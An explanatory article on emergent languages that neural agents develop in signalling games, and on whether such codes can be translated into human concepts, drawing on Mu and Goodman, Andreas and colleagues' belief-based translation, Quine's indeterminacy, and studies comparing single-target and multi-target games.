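# Can languages invented by AI agents be translated into human concepts? What a teacher's messages convey to a student

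## What is an emergent language, and what would translating it involve?

An emergent language is a code that artificial agents develop while they learn a task together, without anyone teaching them a human language. The agents are nearly always neural networks. One agent has information the other needs, a channel connects them, and training rewards the pair when the information gets across. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) surveys 181 publications on such codes, all but five of them from 2017 or later.

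In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a convention of meaning as the solution to a coordination problem in which a sender and a receiver both do better if they settle on the same signals, whichever signals those are. *The rise and evolution of a referential code* (2026) names his signalling game as the formal foundation for much of the research on emergent languages. The codes that neural networks settle on are usually hard for people to read. According to *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026), these codes often differ systematically from human-like language, and closing the gap remains an active research problem.

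### One round of the game

Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, call the two players the teacher and the student. Other authors call them sender and receiver, or speaker and listener. In machine learning, "teacher" and "student" often mean a large trained model and a small one that learns to copy it, but here the student does not copy the teacher. Neither player knows a code at the start, and the teacher's only advantage is that it can see which objects matter.

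A round in Mu and Goodman's version begins with a concept, such as "red triangle". The teacher sees ten pictures that fit the concept (the targets) and ten that don't (the distractors), with the targets marked, but it isn't given the concept itself. Its network turns each picture into a list of numbers, averages the targets and the distractors separately, and uses the two averages to produce a message of at most five tokens from an alphabet of fourteen. The student gets the message and a set of unmarked pictures. It turns the message and each picture into numbers, then compares the message's numbers with each picture's to compute the probability that the picture is a target.

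Then training adjusts both networks. It tries to lower a quantity called the loss,

$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, m),$$

where $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ the right answer for it and $m$ the message. The loss is small when the student gave the right answer a high probability for every picture. Each adjustment changes the weights of both networks slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next round begins.

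The game has many variants. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) uses the plain version, in which the student picks one object out of a line-up. In *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025), the student has no line-up and must reconstruct the object's attributes from the message alone. Mu and Goodman use whole sets of objects instead of a single target, with the aim of making the agents name general concepts.

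### Why no human meaning gets in

Nothing in the loss refers to redness or triangles. The tokens are numbered symbols that mean nothing at the start. In *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024) advise researchers to reward only success at the task, not desired properties of the language, so that any structure that appears comes from the task. The finished code exists only as weights in two networks, so there is no dictionary to consult. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, concluded that each run of a game produces its own code, even when only the random starting point differs.

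Agents also take shortcuts. Rita and colleagues list several experiments in which agents that exchanged messages about images relied on low-level visual features rather than on what the images depicted. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, found another shortcut using 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent saw an object and the other had to name two of its attributes. With 64 tokens to choose from, the pair gave each object its own codes instead of describing its colour and shape. For example, "14, 31" and "40, 1" both stood for the filled red triangle. The agents did almost perfectly on the training objects but succeeded 25.6% of the time on new ones, where blind guessing at two attributes would give about 6%.

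### Tokens and vectors

Messages made of tokens look a little like text, since they have an alphabet, an order and a length. A message can also be a vector, a list of numbers that passes directly from one network to the other. Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, studied 64-number messages. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, called such codes "neuralese" and noted that translating them is difficult because no one is bilingual. Peters and colleagues list 22 publications that use only continuous signals such as vectors and 12 that use both kinds. Most of the others use tokens.

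Vectors are easier to train with than tokens because a small change in one number makes a small change in the student's answer. A choice between tokens jumps from one symbol to another, which gives training no slope to follow. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) introduced the Gumbel-Softmax approximation, which replaces the hard choice with a smooth, partly random blend of all the tokens. In the version that Mu and Goodman use, the student still receives a single token, and the blend is used only to calculate how the teacher's weights should change.

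Vector messages are no longer confined to small experiments. Agents built on large language models normally exchange text, but a growing number of methods pass internal vectors between the models instead. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) compares eighteen of these methods. Vectors are attractive because they can hold more information than text. Liu estimates that one token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while a typical internal vector has room for more than 40,000, although much of that space may hold nothing the receiver needs. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fits one model's vectors to another's input without further training. Since such models first learned from human text, their vectors are not an emergent language in the strict sense. They raise the same difficulty, however, because a person can read a text message between two agents but cannot read a vector.

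### A toy language

In these experiments, a concept is a rule that sorts objects into members and non-members. Formally, it is a function that assigns each object a 1 or a 0. A primitive concept, such as a single colour or shape, is one that the experiment does not build from others. Mu and Goodman define concepts recursively: every primitive is a concept, and applying the logical operators "not", "and" or "or" to concepts yields another concept. Their experiment uses 312 concepts based on six colours and five shapes. The denotation of a message or phrase is the set of objects it picks out.

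A much smaller world might have only four objects: a red triangle, a red circle, a blue triangle and a blue circle. Here are two possible codes for five concepts.

| Concept | Denotation | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red triangle, red circle | a | c d |
| triangle | red triangle, blue triangle | b | e |
| not red | blue triangle, blue circle | c a | d b |
| red and triangle | red triangle | d a b | a |
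| red or triangle | red triangle, red circle, blue triangle | e a b | b b |

A student that has learned either code picks the right objects every time. The loss is equally low for both, so success at these five concepts does not push training toward either one.

Language A is compositional, which means that the meaning of a message follows from its parts and how they combine. *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018) traces this idea to the logician Gottlob Frege. The token a means "red" wherever it occurs, and putting c in front of a message negates it. In Language B, the token d occurs in the messages for both "red" and "not red" and contributes nothing to either. Anyone who knows Language A can work out that the message for a new concept, "not triangle", should be "c b", but the five entries in the table are not enough to work out the message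 in Language B.

Language A has a token for "and". English often leaves the word out and puts the two words side by side, as in "red triangle". Someone looking for "and" in an unfamiliar code therefore can't assume that there is a symbol for it.

Real agents have produced both sorts of code. Kottur and colleagues trained agents to near-perfect rewards in every setting they tried, but got a compositional code only after they cut the describing agent's alphabet to four tokens and wiped its memory between turns. Success on new combinations doesn't prove that a code is compositional. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) reports codes that generalised perfectly even though they mixed their ingredients in ways no one could disentangle. The same paper notes that linguists' definitions of compositionality assume the basic expressions and combination rules are known,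 but a person facing an emergent language doesn't know them.

A code can be perfectly regular and still be built from parts that do not match human concepts. Suppose a third code has one token for "red" and another, z, for the odd pair "red triangle and blue circle". It needs no token for "triangle", because the triangles are exactly the objects to which both tokens apply or neither does. The code has parts and a rule, but English has no word for z. *Concept-Best-Matching* (Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir, 2024) counts a code as compositional only if its symbols correspond to natural-language concepts and a message means the same as the phrase made from the corresponding words, which excludes codes like this one. This stricter definition suits translation, but a code may score low either because its parts are unfamiliar or because it has none.

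Denotation is also limited, because expressions with different meanings can pick out the same objects. In the four-object world, "not red" and "blue" pick out the same two objects, so the student's behavior there can't show which of them "c a" means. Adding a green circle would settle it, because "not red" includes the circle and "blue" doesn't. Any formal test of equal meaning therefore has to include scenes other than the one in which the teacher sent the message.

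### What "translation" can mean

Researchers use the word for three different jobs, and a code may allow one of them while defeating the others.

Token matching pairs single tokens with single human concepts. Carmeli and colleagues count how often each token occurs with each concept and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. For Language A, this ideally gives a small glossary in which a is "red" and b is "triangle", but Language B has no such glossary. The method also assumes that single tokens are the units of meaning, an assumption that *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* identifies in most earlier work. An emergent language might instead put its meanings in groups of tokens, just as the letters of "triangle" mean something only together.

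Rule finding means working out how the message for a complex concept depends on the messages for simpler ones. In Language A, for example, the rule for negating a concept is to put c in front of its message. Mu and Goodman fit a model that takes the messages for two concepts and predicts the teacher's message for their combination. Vector messages have no tokens to pair with anything, but they can still follow rules. Andreas and Klein looked for a single mathematical operation that turns the vector for any description into the vector for its negation.

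Sentence translation turns a whole message into a human sentence without explaining how the message's parts produce its meaning. Levy and colleagues attempt this for messages about photographs, using English captions as examples of what a translation should look like. A phrase book is enough to translate Language B this way. Its entry for "b b" would be "red or triangle", which is correct even though no part of the message means "or". But a phrase book can't be used to translate a message it doesn't list. Good English translations are therefore not evidence that anyone has found the code's words or its grammar.

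### Keeping score

Accuracy is the share of the student's choices that are right, and it should be compared with the score expected from guessing. In Mu and Goodman's game, half the pictures are targets, so guessing scores 50% and a result of 75% is halfway between chance and a perfect score. In Levy and colleagues' hardest game, the same agents scored 93.6% with one distractor and 70.5% with nine. Guessing would score 50% in the first case and 10% in the second, so the lower result is arguably more impressive.

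Mutual information measures how far knowledge of the message reduces uncertainty about the concept. If the five toy concepts are equally common, the uncertainty beforehand is $\log_2 5$, about 2.32 bits, and a message in either language removes all of it. If the teacher used one message for both "red" and "red or triangle", the figure would fall to 1.92. In small samples even meaningless pairings carry some mutual information by luck, so researchers subtract the amount expected from random shuffling:

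$$\mathrm{AMI} = \frac{I - I_0}{H_{\max} - I_0}$$

$I$ is the mutual information between messages and concepts, $I_0$ is its average value after shuffling, and $H_{\max}$ is the larger of the uncertainty about the message and the uncertainty about the concept, each taken alone. This adjusted mutual information is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. Languages A and B both score 1. The measure treats each message as an indivisible label, so it can show that a code is consistent but not that it is compositional.

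Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. "Red and triangle" and "red or triangle" differ by one word, and their messages are one edit apart in Language A and two edits apart in Language B. Researchers often compute such distances for all pairs of concepts and all pairs of messages, then correlate the two lists. This correlation is called topographic similarity, and it is high when similar concepts get similar messages. Carmeli and colleagues point out that it does not map tokens to concepts and correlates poorly with success at the game.

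BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures what share of the single words, pairs and longer runs in a candidate text also occur in a reference text. It usually runs from 0 to 100. Researchers can apply the same calculation to tokens to compare a predicted message with the one the teacher sent. A predicted message can have a high overlap with the original and still contain a serious mistake. For example, "d a b" and "e a b" share two tokens out of three, but a student that receives the second instead of the first will accept two objects too many.

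## When do an agent's message and a human phrase mean the same thing?

A translator of an emergent language has no bilingual speaker to ask, so they have to decide in advance what makes a translation correct. Andreas and colleagues considered three criteria. Under the co-occurrence criterion, a message and a phrase match if agents and people use them in the same situations. The belief criterion requires that they give a listener the same belief about the world, and the action criterion requires that they lead a listener to do the same thing. In easy cases all three criteria pick the same phrase, but they can pick different ones even in a simple game.

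### Use in the same situations

A conventional machine translation program uses many texts that exist in two languages to learn which phrases tend to correspond. For a message $m$, it chooses the phrase $h$ with the highest $p(h \mid m)$, the probability that $h$ appears where the other language has $m$. An emergent language has no such texts. The nearest substitute is to put people in the situations that the agents faced and record what they say.

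Matching messages to phrases used in the same situations works only if people and agents have similar habits. In a talk about their method, Andreas and colleagues illustrated the problem with an intimidating mathematical formula. A cautious person who sees it says "not sure". Some other people say "dunno", which means the same thing, but more of them guess "yes". A program that counts co-occurrences will therefore translate "not sure" as "yes".

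An agent's message and a human phrase can regularly occur together without meaning the same thing. Two cars near a junction might exchange exact coordinates where human drivers would say "in the intersection", but a driver who heard only the phrase would know much less. Matching messages to phrases by how often they occur together also favors common phrases, since a word that people use for nearly everything co-occurs with nearly every message.

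### The hexagon

The belief and action criteria avoid this problem because they are based on a message's effect on the listener. But Andreas and colleagues constructed a small example in which the two criteria lead to opposite translations.

A game has three shapes: a large one with few sides, a large hexagon, and a small one with many sides. One language has a name for each shape, while another has only the words "few" and "many". A player sees the target shape and sends one word to a partner, who can't see the target and must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size. Players with three names always succeed. Players with two words succeed at best two times out of three, because "many" covers both the large hexagon and the small shape.

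Suppose a speaker of the richer language says "hexagon" and a translator must put this into the poorer language. "Many" is true, but it leaves the partner unsure whether the shape is the hexagon or the small one, so the partner may pull the wrong lever. "Few" is false, but it guarantees that the partner pulls the correct lever, "large". The translator must therefore say "many" under the belief criterion and "few" under the action criterion.

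Andreas and colleagues chose the belief criterion because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them. They noted that a translator that aims only at the right action might have to "lie". The action criterion also makes a word's meaning depend on what earns a reward. If the levers stood for many and few sides instead of large and small, the correct translation of "hexagon" would change from "few" to "many", even though its speakers would still use it for the same shape.

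The two criteria diverge more when the listener's actions reveal less about how it understood the message. A listener choosing between two levers can't show which of three shapes it has in mind. In Mu and Goodman's game, the student gives a verdict on every picture, so its verdicts come close to listing the message's denotation, the pictures it applies to. A translation that produced the right verdicts across many sets of pictures is therefore very unlikely to be false in the way the hexagon translation was.

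### Turning beliefs into a dictionary

To apply the belief criterion, someone has to calculate a belief. Call the teacher's situation $s$ and whatever the listener can already see $c$, for context. A listener who knows how often the teacher sends $m$ in each situation can work backwards with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

$$\beta(m,c) = p(s \mid m,c) = \frac{p(m \mid s)\,p(s,c)}{\sum_{s'} p(m \mid s')\,p(s',c)}$$

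The top line multiplies how likely the message is in situation $s$ by how likely that situation and context are together. The bottom line adds up this product for every possible situation, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The result, $\beta$, is the belief distribution. The same formula works for a human phrase $h$, with human speaking habits in place of the teacher's. Andreas and colleagues relied on earlier findings that Bayesian reasoning is a workable model of both people and networks, though neither needs to carry out this calculation internally.

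In an invented example with only one context, the listener sees a magenta patch and a salmon patch, each equally likely to be the target.

| Expression | How often speakers use it for magenta | How often speakers use it for salmon | Listener's belief that the target is magenta |
|---|---|---|---|
| the teacher's vector $m$ | 90% | 15% | 0.86 |
| "pink" | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| "magenta" | 12% | 2% | 0.86 |

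People facing either patch say "pink" far more often than "magenta", so translating by co-occurrence would give "pink", which leaves the listener unsure which patch is meant. "Magenta" is rare, but it favours the magenta patch six to one, as the vector does, and gives the listener exactly the same belief.

The comparison between beliefs uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

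$$D_{KL}(\beta(m,c)\,\|\,\beta(h,c)) = \sum_s p(s \mid m,c)\,\log\frac{p(s \mid m,c)}{p(s \mid h,c)}$$

For each situation, the formula divides its probability given the message by its probability given the phrase. It then averages the logarithms of these ratios, weighting each situation by its probability given the message. Identical beliefs have a divergence of 0. With natural logarithms, the divergence in the invented case is 0 for "magenta" and 0.28 for "pink". The divergence is infinite if the phrase rules out something that the message leaves possible. In the shapes example, the divergence from "hexagon" to "many" is $\log 2$, or 0.69, while the divergence from "hexagon" to "few" is infinite.

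Since a single scene can't settle whether two expressions mean the same, the translation score is an expected divergence, averaged over contexts:

$$q(m,h) = \sum_{s,c} p(s,c \mid m,h)\; D_{KL}(\beta(m,c)\,\|\,\beta(h,c))$$

The weights $p(s,c \mid m,h)$ are largest for situations in which the teacher is likely to send $m$ and a person is likely to say $h$. The translation of $m$ is the phrase with the lowest score. To translate an English phrase into the agents' code, the same method searches the agents' messages for the one closest to the phrase.

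The sums run over every possible situation and context, far too many to compute, so Andreas and colleagues approximated them by sampling. They drew a situation and its context at random, then drew several other situations that could have occurred in that context. They rescaled each belief's probabilities to sum to 1 over this short list, compared the two beliefs, and averaged the results over many draws. The program scored every candidate phrase this way and kept the best.

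The calculation needs two models of speech. One network learned to imitate the teacher's choice of message in each situation, and another learned from records of human play how likely a person was to use each word or phrase in each situation. Andreas and colleagues added a little random noise to each message vector as it passed between players. The noise helped the agents train and smoothed the probabilities used in the score. Without it, an agent might never send exactly the same vector in two situations.

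The method has an advantage when people use different strategies. Some drivers may give their position on the map, and others may give it relative to the other car. Andreas and colleagues showed that if one human strategy matches the agents' strategy perfectly, and the human strategies share no phrases, the score will select phrases only from the matching strategy, even if few people use it. Translating by co-occurrence would favour the phrases used by the majority.

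### A limit on the lost reward

The hexagon example raises the worry that a translator who preserves beliefs will sacrifice performance. Andreas and colleagues proved that the sacrifice has a limit. Suppose the reward always lies between 0 and 1, and the translation has a score $q(m,h)$ of at most $D$. Then a listener who receives the translation expects a reward at most $\sqrt{2D}$ below that of a listener who knows the original code:

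$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{translated}}] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{native}}] - \sqrt{2D}$$

The proof measures the gap between two beliefs by $\delta$, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality limits $\delta$ to at most the square root of half the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the average of $\delta$ over contexts is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. Replacing one belief with the other changes the expected value of any quantity between 0 and 1 by at most $\delta$, a fact the proof uses twice.

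The action that the native listener would choose may have an expected reward up to $\delta$ lower under the belief that the translation causes than under the original belief. The listener who hears the translation chooses the best action under the belief it causes, so this action does at least as well under that belief. Under the original belief, the expected reward of this second action may be lower by up to another $\delta$. Each of the two losses averages at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, so together they average at most $\sqrt{2D}$.

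In the case of the two patches, the translation "pink" has a score of 0.28, which allows a loss of up to 0.75. A native listener picks magenta and is right 86% of the time. A listener who hears "pink" has no reason to prefer either patch, and one who always picked salmon would be right only 14% of the time, a loss of 0.71. The limit is therefore not much looser than it has to be, but it guarantees little unless the translation is very good. Once the score $D$ reaches 0.5, the permitted loss is the whole reward, so the limit guarantees nothing for "hexagon" and "many", whose score is 0.69. It guarantees a loss below 0.1 only if $D$ is below 0.005.

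The proof assumes a game with one message and one action, in which the reward depends only on what the two players see and what the listener does. It also assumes that the listener forms beliefs by Bayes' rule, using an accurate model of how people speak, and chooses the best action given those beliefs.

The printed proof also has a gap. The score gives most weight to contexts in which both the message and the phrase are likely, but the reward depends on every context in which the teacher sends the message. If people rarely use the phrase in some of those contexts, a bad match there hardly raises $D$ but still lowers the reward. The limit holds as stated only if the two ways of averaging agree. Andreas and colleagues presented their theorems as intuition about idealised games and used experiments for games that don't meet the conditions.

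### Colours, birds and cars

Two of the three experiments were reference games. Both players saw two candidates, and the speaker had to identify one for the listener. In the first game the candidates were colours, and the dictionary could include any single word that appeared at least five times in a large collection of human colour names. The second game used photographs of birds, and the dictionary contained the 50 most frequent two-word phrases from human descriptions of them.

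In the third game, two cars had to reach their goals on a small grid of roads without colliding. Neither driver could see the other car. Andreas and colleagues paid pairs of people to play 382 games, in which they sent each other messages of one to three words, and kept 100 of them for testing. The dictionary contained every message that people had sent more than three times.

To test a translation, they gave a listener the translated message and two possible situations and asked which one the speaker had been in. Random guessing scores 50%. In place of human listeners, they used a simple statistical model, fitted to human descriptions, that scores how well a set of words suits a situation. The table combines the reference-game results in the published version with the driving results.

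| Speaker and listener | Translation | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent | none | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Person to human model | none | 83% | 77% | 77% |
| Agent to human model | random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent to human model | co-occurrence | 72% | 57% | 45% |
| Agent to human model | belief | 86% | 75% | 57% |
| Person to agent | random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Person to agent | co-occurrence | 70% | 55% | 45% |
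| Person to agent | belief | 73% | 60% | 61% |

In the colour task, the human model identified the right colour more often from the agents' translated messages than from messages that people had written for the purpose. Andreas and colleagues concluded that the agents had found a better strategy than the people in the dataset and that translation preserved it. The best translations of one vector were "magenta", "hot" and "rose", and those of another were "olive", "puke" and "pea". A third vector was translated as "pinkish", "grey" and "dull", which together suggest a range of washed-out colours that has no everyday English name.

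With birds, too, the belief-based dictionary did almost as well as human descriptions when it translated the agents' messages. It worked much less well in the other direction. When it translated people's descriptions into the agents' code, the agent found the right bird only 60% of the time.

The driving results are weak in both directions. The human model correctly guessed the speaker's situation 57% of the time from belief-based translations, 45% from co-occurrence translations and 50% from randomly chosen phrases. With real human messages it reached 77%, so belief-based translation closed only about a quarter of the gap between random phrases and human messages. Co-occurrence may have done worse than random choice partly by luck, since the test set had 100 games. A driver's situation includes a position, a direction, a goal and a map, and a phrase of three words or fewer can't describe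 much of that.

Andreas and colleagues also measured how well the cars drove. They replayed a person's recorded moves and messages and translated the messages for an agent in the other car. The agent could respond to the person, but the recorded person could not react to the agent. Pairs of agents that shared a code earned an average reward of 1.93 and completed 71% of their tasks. The average reward was 1.54 with belief-based translation, 1.49 with co-occurrence and 1.35 with random phrases, and the completion rates were 67%, 67% and 64%. Because agents that received random messages completed nearly as many tasks as agents that shared a code, success at this game is weak evidence that a translation is correct.

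No person listened to a translation in any of these tests. Andreas and colleagues defended the human model by reporting that it matched human judgments 83% of the time for colours and 77% for birds and driving. These are also its scores for finding the target from people's own messages, so they seem to show that the model usually interprets human descriptions correctly, but not that it would make the same mistakes as a person when given an odd phrase such as "puke".

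### What a fixed list leaves out

The dictionary can only return phrases on its list. For birds, it had to translate every vector into one of 50 two-word phrases, even if none of them fitted. If the lowest score is high, even the best phrase is a poor match, but the score doesn't show what a better phrase would have been.

The method also treats each phrase as a unit. It can match a vector to "not red" if people used that phrase often enough for it to be on the list, but it can't build "not blue" from the entries for "not red" and "blue". The human model is similarly limited because it ignores word order, so it can't determine which word a "not" applies to. Andreas and colleagues left the structure of messages, and the construction of new ones, to later work. Andreas and Klein studied this by comparing the objects that a message and a phrase pick out across alternative scenes.

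Translating the messages requires human speech to compare them with. Collections of descriptions already existed for colours and birds, but the researchers had to hire players for the driving game. Levy and colleagues later used photograph captions from people who had never played the agents' game, which makes examples easier to get. If no human performs the agents' task, there would be no human speech to record. A researcher also needs to know how likely the agent is to send each message in each situation, which an outsider who only intercepted the messages would not know.

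### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

Even without these practical obstacles, if one phrase got a perfect score of 0, other phrases might get the same score. In 1960 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that the same is true of translation in general, using a thought experiment that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains step by step.

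In a thought experiment by Quine, a linguist studies a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". To check this, the linguist points at other rabbits and at an owl, asking "Gavagai?" each time. The speaker agrees for the rabbits and disagrees for the owl. But a second linguist who wrote down "undetached rabbit part" would have received the same answers, because wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts. More pointing can't show which translation is right. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as before, but would first have to translate "same", and the evidence for that translation has the same weakness. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

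The belief criterion can't break such a tie either, because "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" give a listener the same belief in every possible context. This tie is harder to break than the one between "not red" and "blue" in the four-object world, which a single green circle resolves. Similarly, a message for "triangle" would fit "shape with three sides" just as well, and no picture could separate the two.

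The choice between the two translations matters little for predicting what a student will do, because both lead to the same predictions, but it matters more for identifying which concept the networks use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* separates this problem, which concerns what the parts of a sentence refer to, from Quine's more radical suggestion that two translations of an entire language could fit all the evidence and still disagree about what whole sentences mean. Quine thought he had a "trivial proof" of the indeterminacy of reference but came to call the more radical claim a "conjecture".

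One reply to Quine is that translators have more evidence than he allowed. Dolan (1967), writing for researchers in machine translation, argued that Quine's criteria left out relevant information and that his conclusion therefore didn't follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a translation must also preserve the links between sentences, such as when accepting one makes a speaker more likely to accept another. Researchers who study artificial agents are better placed than any field linguist, because they can show the teacher thousands of chosen scenes, send the student any message, and inspect the weights of both networks. A scene that fits one candidate phrase but not another can rule out one of them, so testing many scenes narrows the options, though it doesn't always leave just one.

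*Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* (Bostrom, 1995) argues that indeterminacy is a matter of degree and probably slight. It also rejects the idea, found in some of Quine's writing, that a translation is correct if it is useful. A program that translated German superbly but put "It is not the case that" in front of every sentence would be extremely useful, because anyone could delete the extra words, yet every sentence it produced would mean the opposite of the original. The action criterion has the same defect, because a listener who knew about the prefix would act correctly even though every translation was wrong.

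Quine was more optimistic about translating logical words than about translating a word for rabbits. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Quine described how a linguist could get "a plausible line" on words such as "and", "or" and "not". The linguist compares the situations in which people assent to a compound sentence with those in which they assent to its parts. If they accept the compound only when they accept both parts, it probably contains a word that means "and".

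## Which games lead agents to name general concepts?

A linguist can look for a word that means "and" only if the speakers have words for kinds of things, such as red things or triangles. In the signalling game, which most researchers use, agents have little need for such words. The teacher describes one object, the student picks it from a set, and any message that distinguishes that object from the others is enough. *ELCC* (2024), a collection of emergent languages from published experiments, counts 43 papers that use minor variations of this game.

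### What one blue circle can't show

Suppose the target is a blue circle and the only distractor is a red triangle. In the world of four objects, the teacher's message could mean any of four things and still be right: "blue", "circle", "blue or circle", or "blue circle". Swapping the distractor for a blue triangle rules out "blue" and "blue or circle". But no distractor can rule out "blue circle", because an exact description of a single target is never wrong. A teacher can therefore win every round without having a message for "blue". Denamganaï (2026) concludes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a game with one target can never test whether a message means "blue" rather than "blue circle".

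A game with several targets can lead agents to name general concepts. If the targets are a blue circle and a blue triangle, "blue circle" describes only one of them, while "blue" describes both. A set of targets can also illustrate a concept like "red or blue", which a single object can't, since a red object is just as good an example of "red".

Photographs give agents even more ways to avoid human concepts. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt a game by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues. Both agents see the same two photographs of different things, and the teacher sends one symbol to indicate the target. The photographs covered 463 categories, and the best pair of agents was right 100% of the time on new photographs. The researchers then replaced the numbers representing each photograph with random numbers, which left nothing to name. The agents still succeeded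 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The agents seem to have been comparing the two inputs instead of describing either. When Bouchacourt and Baroni switched which of two random inputs was the target, the teacher's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. A person could play the same way by saying "the brighter one", which works for almost any two pictures and doesn't name what is in them. The agents' internal representations also matched the categories less closely than the inputs did. On a scale where 1 means most alike, the similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the teacher's network, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

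Lazaridou and colleagues had already tried to fix this by showing the two agents different photographs of the same two categories. If the teacher sees one beaver and the student another, the agents can't rely on the details of one photograph. Bouchacourt and Baroni found that this helped only partly. The best pair trained this way scored 83% on new photographs and still scored 87% on random numbers. Training was also much less reliable, with only 19 of 100 runs reaching a success rate of 80%, compared with 96 of 100 when the agents saw the same photographs.

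Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved that a game with one target doesn't favour sensible meanings even in principle. They assumed that the distractors are random and that the student makes the best possible use of each message. With one distractor, the best code is then the one that minimises

$$\sum_m p(m)^2,$$

where $p(m)$ is the share of objects that get message $m$. The sum is the probability that the distractor happens to have the same message as the target, which would force the student to guess. It depends on how many objects share a message but not on which ones.

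With two messages for the four objects, for example, one code could separate red from blue. Another could use one message for the red triangle and the blue circle, and the other message for the remaining two objects. The sum is one half for both codes, and both students are right 75% of the time. Real networks can't compute every possible function, so the first code may be easier for them to learn, but both codes earn the same reward.

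### From one target to a set

Mu and Goodman compared three games. The single reference game has one target. The set reference game has several, and both agents see the same pictures. In the concept game, each agent gets its own pictures of the same concept, so the student has to recognise members that the teacher never saw.

The networks have the same design in all three games. Each agent has a convolutional network, which processes the pictures, and a recurrent network, which writes or reads the message one token at a time. To judge a picture, the student multiplies the numbers representing the message by the corresponding numbers representing the picture, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability that the picture is a target. It judges each picture separately, so it can accept any number of targets.

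Mu and Goodman ran one set of experiments with ShapeWorld, a program that draws coloured shapes. Its five shapes and six colours give eleven primitive concepts. The experiments used 312 concepts, which matches the number that can be built from one primitive or from two joined by "and" or "or", with or without "not" before each. This count leaves out duplicates and concepts that fit everything or nothing. One primitive gives 22 concepts, such as "red" and "not red". A colour and a shape give 240 more, such as "red and not triangle". Two colours or two shapes give the last 50, such as "red or blue" and "not red and not blue".

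The other experiments used photographs of 200 bird species and treated each species as a concept. The bird games therefore test whether agents can name a natural category, but they contain no logical operators.

The ShapeWorld results show a trade-off:

| Game | Targets | Pictures | Accuracy on unseen concepts | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference | one | shared | 98% | 0.04 |
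| Set reference | several | shared | 87% | 0.59 |
| Concept | several | different for each agent | 75% | 0.66 |

The agents in the single reference game were almost always right, yet their messages matched the concepts barely better than chance. They didn't have to reuse messages, because fourteen tokens in five positions allow more than half a million sequences. In the set games, the agents made more mistakes but used their messages far more consistently. The bird games showed the same pattern, with lower mutual information.

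Mu and Goodman also measured the entropy of the messages for a given concept, which is the uncertainty about what the teacher will send. It is 0 if the teacher always uses the same message for that concept, and 3 bits if it chooses evenly among eight messages. Entropy was highest in the single reference game and lowest in the concept game. Low entropy alone doesn't show that messages name concepts, since a teacher that sent the same message for every concept would also have an entropy of 0, but its messages would have no mutual information with the concepts.

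The agents in the set games faced harder questions, so the drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that they communicated worse. In the single reference game, an unseen concept can only be a new pairing of colour and shape, such as "green square", because a single object has one of each. The set games also test new concepts that use "or" and "not".

Ten examples may not be enough to identify a concept, either. If a teacher sees ten red targets with random shapes, there is a 48% chance that at least one of the five shapes is missing. If none of the targets is a square, the pictures fit "red and not square" as well as "red". Confusing the two does no harm in the set reference game, where the student sees the same pictures. In the concept game, the student may be shown a red square and wrongly reject it.

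Mu and Goodman also found that larger sets of targets produced more systematic languages. When they tested agents on games the agents hadn't trained for, those trained on either set game could play the single reference game and continued to use systematic messages, but those trained on the single reference game did badly with sets. This is what one would expect if only the agents trained on sets had learned general concepts. A message for "blue" can help to pick out one blue object, but a comparison between two particular pictures doesn't help to find ten blue ones.

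### Later tests of the advantage

Few researchers have taken up games with several targets. In the most direct follow-up, *CTD*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) trained agents on single concepts before asking them to describe combinations. In the first stage, they varied the number of targets the teacher saw. Going from two targets to one made their main method's messages almost random by every measure of compositionality. With two older ways of producing discrete messages, having fewer targets also made the messages less compositional, but on some data it made the student more accurate, as in Mu and Goodman's experiments.

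Carmeli and colleagues then compared using 20 targets with using only one in the second stage, when the agents already had messages for single concepts. The student had to find one target among 21 candidates, so guessing would succeed about 5% of the time.

| Pictures | Targets shown to the teacher | Accuracy | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 20 | 98.8% | 0.745 |
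| Coloured shapes | 1 | 69.6% | 0.696 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 20 | 71.0% | 0.895 |
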